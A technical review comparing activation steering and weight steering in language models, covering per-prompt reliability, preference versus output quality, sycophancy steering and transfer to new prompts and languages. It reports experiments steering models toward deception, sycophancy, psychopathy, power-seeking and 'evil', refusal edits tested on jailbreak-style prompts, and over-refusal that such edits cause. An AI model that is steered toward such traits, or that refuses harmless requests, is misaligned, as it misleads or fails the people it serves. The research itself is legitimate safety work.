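Xu and colleagues treat a steering vector as a change to the bias, which is one of the model's weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", but they are discussing weight matrices, so the two claims don't conflict.

A matrix always maps a zero input to a zero output, and doubling its input doubles its output. Adding a nonzero constant vector $v$ has neither property, so no matrix can add the same $v$ to every possible input. That requires a bias. Glass and colleagues can instead edit the matrices to scale up or remove however much of a direction is already present.

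Only some models have a bias that you can edit. GPT-2 has one on the output of each MLP, so you could add a steering vector to it and get exact activation steering with ordinary software, provided you wanted the vector at every token, including those in the prompt. The Llama models, which make up three of the five that Glass and colleagues tested, have no such bias. Neither does Gemma 3, as Mazzawi and colleagues point out. Xu and colleagues' formula is still correct for these models, since you can set $b$ to zero and add $\Delta b$ as the model runs. But the existing weights have no place to store $\Delta b$, so you would have to add a new parameter, and anyone running the model would need software that supports it.

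The alternative is an approximation that relies on the fact about $a \cdot h$ from the two-number example. If the inputs to a matrix have a nearly constant component, the matrix can use it in place of a bias. There is evidence that models do something like this on their own. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models use a few extremely large activations to create what act as bias terms in attention. GPT-2 models trained with explicit attention biases performed just as well and didn't develop those large values. This finding covers only attention and a few tokens, so it doesn't guarantee that the input to every MLP matrix has a usable constant.

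Mazzawi and colleagues fit the offset into Gemma 3's last MLP matrix by least squares, choosing the matrix change whose output comes closest to the desired shift on a set of recorded activations. Gemma rescales the MLP's output to a standard size before adding it to the residual stream, so a constant added before the rescaling is not quite constant after it. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore adjust the target for the rescaling and limit the target's length. The same problem applies to Wang and colleagues' trained vectors, which they also added before the rescaling in the same family of models.

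Mazzawi and colleagues used this method, along with changes to other MLP matrices, to store small made-up dictionaries in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With 32 entries, the edited model retrieved the right value 91% of the time when the questions had the same wording as those used to compute the edit. With different wording, accuracy fell to 42.7%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, but because they changed several matrices at once, it isn't clear how much of it comes from the imitation bias. The risk is still inherent in the approach, because a matrix fitted to act like a constant on one set of inputs won't necessarily do so on inputs that look different.

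## How reliably does each route produce the intended behaviour?

Steering can fail in at least three ways. The model's average behaviour may not change. The average may shift as intended while responses to some prompts don't change or shift the opposite way. Or the trait may appear in text too garbled or off-topic to use. Researchers have checked activation steering for all three failures, but for weight steering they have mostly reported averages.

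### Average effects and individual prompts

The early evidence on individual prompts comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built CAA vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Every test question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. They scored the model's leaning as

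$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

Steerability here is the slope of a straight line fitted to measurements of $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If $m$ rises from −3 to −1 to 1 as the strength goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question.

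A steering vector can have a positive average slope even when many questions have negative slopes. If six questions have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, but the vector works against the intended behaviour on 40% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found a wide spread of slopes, including negative ones, for all 40 behaviours. For several behaviours, almost half the slopes were negative, and for many, the median slope was close to zero.

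The answer format caused some of this unreliability. Many vectors worked much better when the desired answer had one particular letter, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour, which should have kept the vectors from encoding a letter. The favoured letter differed between behaviours. This bias and a similar one for "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

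Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty seems to lie mostly in the behaviour or its dataset. Adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour didn't change the ranking of behaviours much in Llama (correlation with the original results 0.89), but changed it more in Qwen (0.69).

A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, though. If steering moves $m$ from 6 to 5, the model still picks the same option. Likewise, a vector with a positive slope on every question might never change a choice.

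Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also tried seven ways of prompting the model while collecting activations, and none was clearly best, although vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

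CAA steers with the average of the differences within its training pairs, and it was more likely to succeed when those differences pointed in roughly the same direction, because their mean then represents them well. When they disagree, the mean can fail for some pairs. For example, if two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (−1, 1), the mean is (1, 1). This is at right angles to the second difference, so adding it has no effect along that pair's direction.

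In a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple when a model doesn't represent the behaviour along a straight line. Weight edits might work better because their effect depends on the input, but Braun doesn't test any.

### Which behaviours respond, and at what strength

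Writing an answer is a very different task from choosing a multiple-choice letter. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on free-text answers. They used the persona-vector method to build vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, then added them at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on expression of the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

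As steering strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked, and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Average trait scores also differed greatly between kinds of behaviour, as this comparison with prompting the same model shows.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours (such as deception and sycophancy) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
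| Persona archetypes (such as a pirate or a vegan advocate) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (such as Marie Curie) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but prompting was often better at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that a steering vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Llama evidently has that knowledge, since it scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted. A more exact conclusion is that one vector, at the only layer they tried, didn't bring that knowledge out.

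The paper's description of the strength experiment nearly reverses the ranking in the table. Persona archetypes and style cues reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peak lower. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Public figures come last in both, so that finding is the safest.

High trait scores didn't guarantee usable answers. Steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. These averages cover all the trials, presumably including steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so a well-tuned vector should do better. Still, coherence falls as soon as you raise the strength, so the setting with the highest trait score may not be the best overall.

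For the vegan persona, the one behaviour that Bas and Novak plot in detail, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before the text became incoherent. Braun and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is because larger samples give more consistent vectors. Vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely from one draw to the next, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

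Studies disagree about whether the separation between positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector will work. Bas and Novak found no correlation between separation and success across the 50 behaviours ($r = -0.045$), but Braun and colleagues found that better-separated datasets were easier to steer.

The two results may not conflict, because they measure separation differently. Braun and colleagues divide the distance between the means of the two sets of activations by the spread around those means. If the means are 10 apart and the spread is 10, the result is 1, and the sets overlap heavily. If the means are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, the result is 4, and the sets barely overlap. Bas and Novak don't adjust for spread. They also describe separation as a distance between activations in one place and as a gap in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which they measured.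 Their result is a good reason not to judge a vector by its length, but it is weak evidence on whether consistent training pairs make better vectors.

### Preference and utility

Raising the steering strength can make a model favour the desired answer and also make it worse at answering at all. Xu and colleagues separate these effects. For a question $q$, take one answer $A_p$ that shows the trait and a matching answer $A_n$ that shows its opposite. Preference compares the two:

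$$\text{Preference} = \ln \frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

Utility asks how likely the model is to give either of them. If $S$ is the sum of the two probabilities, then

$$\text{Utility} = \ln \frac{S}{1 - S}$$

Both are log-odds, so zero means even odds. Suppose a user thinks that penguins live at the North Pole and asks for confirmation. "Yes" is the sycophantic answer and "No" is the honest one. These made-up probabilities show what might happen as the steering strength rises:

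| Strength | P(Yes) | P(No) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 | 2.20 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| High | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 | −2.20 |

Moderate steering reverses the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" without degrading its output. High steering makes "Yes" four times as likely as "No", the strongest preference in the table, but 90% of the time the model produces something other than these answers, such as a string of repeated words.

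When each answer is a single token, preference is exactly the $m$ that Tan and colleagues measured, so their slopes contain no information about utility. A vector could score very well on their test at a strength that leaves the model unable to hold a conversation.

The utility measure is also flawed, because it counts only two answers as valid. "They live in the south" is a good reply to the penguin question but would lower the score. The problem gets worse with long answers, because even a competent model is very unlikely to produce either reference answer word for word. Utility then partly measures how closely the model follows the expected wording.

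Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B while varying the strength of steering vectors, LoRAs and edits to a full weight matrix. Each intervention acted at a single layer about halfway through the model. In all three cases, preference rose almost linearly with strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on either side. Editing the weights therefore doesn't avoid the trade-off between the trait and the quality of the output.

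Interventions with similar curves can still produce quite different results. The table gives their scores on a set of two-way choices about psychopathic attitudes and on free-text answers that a judge model rated for power-seeking. Every intervention here used ordinary supervised fine-tuning except the mean-difference vector, which needs no training.

| Intervention | Psychopathy, Gemma / Qwen (%) | Power-seeking, Gemma / Qwen (0 to 4) |
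|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 50 | 1.87 / 2.24 |
| Mean-difference vector | 53 / 55 | 2.95 / 3.17 |
| Trained vector | 97 / 97 | 3.30 / 3.58 |
| LoRA | 100 / 99 | 3.41 / 3.05 |
| Full-matrix edit | 100 / 97 | 3.50 / 3.53 |

The weight edits are far more reliable than the mean-difference vector, but the trained vector's results show that most of this gap comes from training. A third test combines concept strength, fluency and instruction-following into a score from 0 to 2. On Qwen, the trained vector scored 1.58, ahead of LoRA at 1.32 and the full-matrix edit at 1.13. On Gemma, the three scores were close. The psychopathy test has only 100 questions, so differences of two or three points on it mean little.

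### Does leaving the activation manifold explain the trade-off?

Xu and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the curves. They suppose that a model's activations on ordinary inputs stay close to a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and that the later layers learned to process activations near that surface. A small steering step moves the activation towards the trait while keeping it near the surface. A large step moves it into regions the later layers were not trained on, and the output degrades.

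They turn this into a formula with a validity factor $D(m)$, where $m$ now stands for the steering strength:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

The factor is 1 when the activation is on the surface, at strength $m_0$, and shrinks as it moves away. $L$ and $p$ control how fast it shrinks. Utility is a constant multiple of $D(m)$ plus an offset. Preference also includes a term that grows with the strength:

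$$\text{Preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$$

We can see how this behaves by setting $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $\alpha = 1$ and the other constants to zero, and comparing two values of $p$.

| Strength $m$ | Preference with $p = 1$ | Preference with $p = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 1.94 |

The same formula gives an inverted U when $p = 1$, like the one Bas and Novak saw in trait scores, and levels off when $p = 1/2$, like Xu and colleagues' own curves.

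The formula for the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, including separate values of $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ for positive and negative strengths. With that much flexibility, it isn't surprising that the formula usually accounted for more than 95% of the variation in a smooth curve. On the test questions, Xu and colleagues fitted the constants afresh instead of predicting the new curves from the old ones. Even so, the formula accounted for only 70% of the variation in one LoRA curve.

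The explanation also rests on assumptions that can't be checked with these fits. Xu and colleagues use the shape of the curves to infer the distance from the surface, and don't measure it from the activations. They further assume that the steering direction doesn't directly affect utility, so any loss of quality must come from leaving the surface. A vector that encoded "write badly" as well as the trait would break this assumption, but its utility curve might look much the same.

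The formula also assumes that steering moves the activation along a straight line, which is a problem for weight steering. The assumption holds for an added vector and for an edit to one matrix, because doubling the edit doubles $\Delta W\,h$. But weight steering usually edits many layers, so each later layer receives inputs that earlier edits have already changed, and the path bends. Kasliwal and colleagues saw a sudden jump in over-refusal in a model with LoRA on every linear layer, and Xu and colleagues' single-layer curves wouldn't necessarily predict it.

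### Sycophancy as a hard case

Sycophancy is among the most common targets for steering, and the results conflict. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, expressed doubt about the answers, and counted how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

The steering directions came from trained linear probes, simple classifiers that separate two sets of activations with a flat boundary. Each direction is perpendicular to its probe's boundary. The probes covered the residual stream, the MLPs, and individual attention heads (each layer has several working in parallel). Steering with random directions served as a control.

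| Intervention | Gemma: correct answers abandoned (%) | Llama: correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |

On Llama, steering the residual stream cut the rate by 7.5 points, about as much as random directions did elsewhere in the model (7 to 9 points). The comparison isn't exact, because Genadi and colleagues don't report a figure for random directions in the residual stream itself. Only steering the attention heads clearly beat its control, by 10.7 points on Gemma and 17.7 on Llama.

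When the model wrote its second answer, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering these heads weakens the objection's influence, making the model rely more on its first answer. Steering the same Gemma model towards truthfulness raised its accuracy but did little to stop it giving in to objections, so producing the right answer and keeping it after an objection appear to be partly separate abilities.

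Their residual-stream probe classified Gemma's activations with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with it had almost no effect. Later layers don't necessarily use a direction that separates two sets of activations well.

Sometimes a direction only appears to separate two behaviours. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) examined the residual stream just before Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B replied to pushback. They tested whether a mean-difference direction could predict if the model would give in. In a pilot on Qwen with 52 episodes, it seemed to work. Given one episode where the model gave in and one where it didn't, the direction ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

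But the pilot tested the direction on the same episodes that had produced it. In Qwen's 1,536-dimensional residual stream, a mean difference computed from only 52 examples can separate almost any two groups, even randomly labelled ones. With more data and new questions, the figure fell to 58% for Qwen and 55% for Llama, below the 70% threshold that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance. The same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had pushed back at all, so it could find a direction when one existed.

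They ran no steering experiments, and their models are smaller than Genadi and colleagues'. The difference from that 99.6% may also have a simpler cause. Genadi and colleagues trained their probes on conversations labelled as sycophantic or not, and in their examples the sycophantic replies open with phrases like "You are absolutely correct". Recognising such a reply is much easier than predicting one before the model has written it.

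Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, provide a counterexample in which steering the residual stream works. They built CAA vectors from 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and then asks the model for its own. When choosing a layer, they excluded settings where the total probability of the two valid answers fell below half its original value. Xu and colleagues use the same total to measure utility, so the check rules out vectors that work only by breaking the model.

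Three steered models answered 20 open-ended prompts, each containing a plausible but misguided belief. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Sycophancy at strength −3 / 0 / +3 | Prompts up / down at −3 | Prompts up / down at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 / 23.0 / 49.5 | 3 / 8 | 14 / 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 / 27.2 / 28.0 | 0 / 12 | 9 / 4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 / 21.5 / 41.8 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 4 |

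Coherence stayed close to 90 throughout, far above Bas and Novak's average. However, each model's sycophancy shifted clearly in only one direction. SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 became much more sycophantic at +3, but their drops at −3 were within two standard errors of zero. OLMo 3 became less sycophantic at −3 and hardly changed on average at +3. In most settings, sycophancy also moved the wrong way on some prompts, as Tan and colleagues would have predicted. Twenty prompts are too few to estimate how often that happens.

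These papers also use the same word for different behaviours. Yang and colleagues steered agreement with a user's opinions, while Genadi and colleagues tried to stop models abandoning correct answers under pressure. A vector that changes the first behaviour might not affect the second.

A vector that produces the intended behaviour may also affect other behaviours. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model's activations differ between sycophantic agreement and agreement with a fact, but that a steering direction computed from both kinds together did not appear to affect one more than the other. Subtracting such a vector may make the model less likely to agree with users who are right.

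*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares CAA with ready-made vectors for critical roles. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary, vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas achieved 68% to 98% of CAA's reduction in sycophancy and preserved accuracy when the user was right, even though they pointed in largely unrelated directions. There may be several ways to make a model less sycophantic, and the most obvious contrast in the training data isn't always the most selective. The comparison uses ten random vectors as controls, each at the same strength as the vector under test. This is sensible because any large enough addition disturbs a model, and a single random vector might happen to help or harm.

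### The missing tests for weight steering

Published results for weight steering contain much less of this detail. Xu and colleagues report averages for their weight edits. Kasliwal and colleagues, whose experiments are closer to full contrastive weight steering, report refusal rates for whole categories of prompts from a single random seed. Neither set of results shows how many prompts there are on which a weight edit moves the model away from the intended behaviour.

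Weight edits may do better on individual prompts because fine-tuning penalises the model for every training example it gets wrong, whereas averaging activations is done without testing the vector on any of them. But weight steering combines two fine-tuned models by subtraction, and the resulting model isn't tested during training. A steering vector that is trained, rather than computed as a mean difference, is also penalised for its errors on each example, and it needs no subtraction afterwards.

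Random seeds also matter more for weight steering. A mean-difference vector involves no randomness once the examples are fixed. Weight steering takes the difference between two fine-tunes, and each depends on its random starting values and the order of its training examples. If the random errors in the two runs are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a typical error about 1.4 times that of one run. If the fine-tunes shift the trait by equal and opposite amounts, the trait part of the difference is twice that of one run, which would more than make up for the added error. If the opposite fine-tune learns little about the trait, as may happen when the model already behaves the way that fine-tune trains it to, subtracting it adds noise but almost no signal.

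Repeated fine-tunes have to be compared by the behaviour they produce rather than by their directions, since Wang and colleagues found that quite different vectors can have the same effect. Fierro and Roger compared the two routes on unfamiliar sycophancy prompts, but a test of reliability could start with familiar ones. It would compute Tan and colleagues' slopes for both routes on the same questions, use several seeds for each fine-tune, and check utility at every strength. It should also include a trained steering vector, because otherwise an advantage for weight steering might only show that training works better than averaging.

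## Which route carries over better to unfamiliar prompts?

Weight edits seem to carry over to unfamiliar prompts better than the simplest steering vectors, which are computed as a difference of means. Their advantage over trained activation methods is much less clear. Very few experiments test both routes on the same unfamiliar prompts, so any ranking is provisional.

The question matters because people build the direction from examples they can judge, then rely on it where they can't. It is easy to tell whether a model is flattering a user who thinks penguins live at the North Pole, but much harder to tell whether it is flattering a researcher about a forty-page proof. If the direction encodes something like "contradict the user in short factual answers", it will pass every test on penguins without reducing flattery about the proof.

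Prompts can be unfamiliar to different degrees. New wording or a new language leaves the request much the same, while a new kind of task can change how the trait appears. Fierro and Roger tested contrastive weight steering on unfamiliar prompts, but the evidence below comes from other groups' experiments.

### What happens outside the examples

The mathematics gives some reason to expect trouble for both routes. Kunda and colleagues turn a weight edit into a steering vector by averaging its effect, $g(x)$, over a set of sample inputs. Their limit on the averaging error applies only to those samples. By similar reasoning, for a new input $x$ the fixed vector $v$ satisfies

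$$\|g(x) - v\| \le Q\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the farthest sample and $Q$ limits how fast $g$ changes, provided that limit still holds out there. So the further you go from the examples, the more the vector and the weight edit can disagree.

The inequality doesn't show which of them is right. For example, the earlier edit adds half of an activation's first entry to its second. If every sample was close to (1, 0), the matching vector adds 0.5 to the second entry. On an unfamiliar input of (4, 0), the vector still adds 0.5, while the edit adds 2. On (−1, 0), the vector adds 0.5 again, but the edit subtracts 0.5 and makes the model *less* likely to flatter. The vector can't adapt to new inputs, whereas the edit adapts by extrapolating, which may or may not be what you want.

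### Steering vectors on new prompts

Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often generalised well to changed prompts, but that for several behaviours a reasonable change made the vector fail. Vectors tended to transfer better when the model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for using steering as a safeguard, because correction is most needed when the model behaves differently in a new setting.

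*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports a worse result from a test on 540 entirely new questions covering nine behaviours. Llama 3 70B Instruct rated each steered answer for the behaviour and for coherence. At steering strengths between −2 and 2, the behaviour scores rose very slightly, if at all, and the paper concludes that the vectors made no obvious difference. Coherence still fell, and much faster in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 70-billion-parameter one.

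The two findings can both be true if steering vectors transfer less well the more the prompts change, since rewording a prompt changes it less than writing new questions does. A few vectors could also have worked despite the overall trend, given how much the behaviours Tan and colleagues tested differed from one another. Neither experiment included a weight edit, so they show that steering vectors can fail to transfer, but not that weight edits would have done better.

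### The same direction in weights and in activations

When the two routes are compared, usually only the weight edit comes from training, so a difference in results could be due to the training rather than to editing weights. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by converting a steering vector directly into a weight edit.

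They start with a weight matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream, and split it by singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular input directions $v_i$, each with a number $\sigma_i$ for how strongly $W$ responds to it. If $\bar s$ is the steering vector rescaled to length one and $\mu$ is the matrix's average input on the examples, the edit is

$$\Delta W = \bar s\,a^\top, \qquad a = \sum_i \text{sign}(\mu \cdot v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i$$

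This is a rank-one edit, so for any input $h$ it adds $(a \cdot h)\,\bar s$. For the average input, every term in $a \cdot \mu$ has the form $\sigma_i\,|\mu \cdot v_i|$, which can't be negative, so the edit pushes towards the trait. For an input quite different from the average, $a \cdot h$ can be negative, and the edit then pushes away from the trait. For example, suppose two directions have $\sigma$ values of 3 and 1, and the average input is (2, −1) along them. Then $a$ is (3, −1) and $a \cdot \mu$ is 7, but for a new input of (−1, 2), $a \cdot h$ is −5.

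Perin and colleagues first compared several methods on the standard persona-vector questions, before turning to unfamiliar prompts. One of the methods was contrastive weight steering, so the comparison is an independent test of Fierro and Roger's method. For each method, they chose the setting that raised the trait most while keeping a coherence score of at least 70. To lower the trait, they reversed the sign of that setting and told the model in the system prompt to show the trait. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

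| Model and trait | Raising the trait: unsteered / vector / converted edit / contrastive weight steering | Lowering the trait: unsteered / vector / converted edit / contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 0 / 14 / 63 / 91 | 95 / 59 / 0 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 17 / 62 / 99 / 99 | 98 / 79 / 2 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 4 / 64 / 95 / 87 | 92 / 54 / 15 / 25 |
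| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 0 / 9 / 62 / 66 | 70 / 13 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 11 / 89 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 39 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 4 / 90 / 90 / 91 | 65 / 11 / 3 / 6 |

Contrastive weight steering beat the vector in all twelve comparisons, though only by half a point when raising sycophancy in Qwen. The converted edit beat the vector in eleven, without any training. The lowering test changed the setting slightly, because it used strengths chosen for a different purpose. But the same kind of system prompts had also produced the examples, so these results mostly show how the methods perform on familiar prompts.

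The test on unfamiliar tasks used only the converted edit. Perin and colleagues applied the evil edit to Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement; the hallucination edit to TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions; and the sycophancy edit to questions in which users state their opinions. Higher scores mean better judgement or more truthfulness in the first three rows below, and more sycophancy in the last three.

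| Test, on Llama 3.1 8B | Edit subtracted | Unedited | Edit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 55.5 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| TruthfulQA, top answer correct | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.0 |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | 56.3 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, language-technology research | 92.1 | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| Sycophancy, philosophy | 88.2 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| Sycophancy, politics | 75.3 | 83.5 | 82.7 |

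Eleven of the twelve scores moved in the intended direction, and Perin and colleagues conclude that the effects largely transfer. However, the effects can be much smaller on unfamiliar prompts. Subtracting the sycophancy edit cut the score from 92 to 15 on familiar questions, while the same kind of subtraction lowered scores on the opinion tests by only 3 to 8 points and left the model highly sycophantic.

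These figures aren't directly comparable, because they use different scales and a system prompt was pushing the model to flatter on the familiar questions. Still, a developer who expected the second result to resemble the first would be badly disappointed. Perin and colleagues didn't run activation steering on these tasks. It may have done worse, as it did on the familiar questions, but this experiment can't show that.

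### Refusal edits on unfamiliar attacks

The effects on refusal are larger. Kasliwal and colleagues tested the version of their method that edits under 5% of the parameters. They used three outside collections of harmful requests: HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which cover many kinds of harm, and WildJailbreak, which contains requests phrased to get around a model's training. They had built each edit using only prompts from one category of harm, paired with stock phrases. The ranges below cover the five categories.

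| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: unedited / edited (% refused) | Gemma-3-4B-IT: unedited / edited (% refused) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.5 / 96.5–100 | 84.0 / 98.0–100 |
| WildJailbreak | 32.0 / 53.4–92.4 | 0.0 / 33.0–88.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 75.0 / 88.4–96.4 | 54.5 / 77.0–87.0 |

The WildJailbreak result is the most impressive because its prompts are worded so differently from the training prompts. An edit trained on requests about crime raised Gemma's refusal rate from 0% to 88.6%.

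The edits also carried over between categories, perhaps too much. On SORRY-Bench's health questions, the unedited Llama refused 50%, the edit trained on health refused 80%, and the edits trained on crime, legal and sexual content each refused 90%. In Gemma, the health edit tied for the lowest refusal rate of the five edits on these questions. SORRY-Bench has 440 questions in 44 categories, so there seem to be only ten health questions, and the difference between the Llama edits is a single answer. But if an edit trained on health raises refusals there no more than the others do, it probably makes the model more likely to refuse in general.

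Every number in the table above would also rise if the edits simply made the models more likely to refuse any prompt. Ruling this out would require *harmless* prompts as unfamiliar as the harmful ones, but Kasliwal and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts only on the dataset they had used to choose the steering strengths. Over-refusal there was fairly low, between 1.0% and 11.2% for these two models, partly because the researchers had picked strengths that kept it under a limit. On the outside tests, they compared the edited models only with the unedited ones, so these results don't show which route carries over better either.

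### A change of language

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test that includes both weight changes and activation steering. It compares 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning as baselines, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The LoRA baseline is related to weight steering but not the same, because it uses ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the target concept and doesn't subtract an opposite fine-tune.

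They fixed each method's strength using English prompts, then gave the steered models matching prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($C$), addressed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. This punishes an answer that succeeds on one count and fails on another. One that expresses the concept clearly and reads well but barely addresses the question gets 1.5, and one that ignores the question gets nothing. Retention is the improvement in $O$ over the unsteered model in the four other languages, divided by the improvement in English. A retention of 1 means that the whole benefit carried over.

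On the smaller model, thirteen methods worked well enough in English to make a comparison with other languages meaningful. For most of them, the concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages. But steering damaged instruction-following more in those languages than in English for eleven of the thirteen methods, and fluency more for nine. The eleven include both prompting methods and full fine-tuning, though the difference for full fine-tuning was only 0.001 points. FLAS, one of the two exceptions, lost more than half of its effect on the concept, so it did not carry over well either. The larger model shows the same pattern, with more damage to instruction-following for fourteen of fifteen methods.

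The table shows four methods. DiffMean adds the usual difference of mean activations at one layer. A-PSR is a trained activation method that acts at all layers and adjusts how much it adds to each token based on that token's activation.

| Model and method | Gain in concept score: English / other languages | Loss in instruction score: English / other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 1.00 |
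| 2B, LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 2B, DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 9B, LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 9B, DiffMean | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.88 |

On the 2-billion-parameter model, LoRA kept twice as large a share of its benefit as DiffMean did. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the two kept nearly equal shares, although DiffMean's benefit was smaller to begin with. Two models are too few to tell whether model size explains the change.

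On the smaller model, DiffMean steering loses more than half of its overall benefit in the other languages, even though its concept gain averages 0.31, the same as in English. Its loss in fluency grows from 0.26 to 0.58 points, and its loss in instruction-following grows by about as much. A transfer test that measures only the target trait can therefore miss most of the decline.

Changing the language is also a fairly easy test. The requests stay the same, so the concept should look much the same in the answers. This test is weak evidence that a direction learned from short factual questions would work on long technical ones. The scores are somewhat uncertain too, because GPT-4o-mini may judge Korean less accurately than English.

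### Would a better activation method close the gap?

Most of the evidence for weight edits comes from comparisons with a weak baseline, a mean-difference vector added at one layer. Several results suggest that a stronger baseline would do considerably better.

The clearest case is A-PSR, which kept as much of its benefit as LoRA did on the smaller model and slightly more on the larger one. On the larger model, it also lost much less instruction-following in the unfamiliar languages. Training alone doesn't explain this. Yang and colleagues also trained a vector that adds a constant at one layer, and it retained only 0.57 of its benefit on the smaller model and barely worked in English on the larger one. The single-layer version of A-PSR, which still adjusts its amount to the input, retained 0.82 and 0.93. Adapting to the input may therefore matter more than covering every layer, though the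 two single-layer methods also differ in how they are trained.

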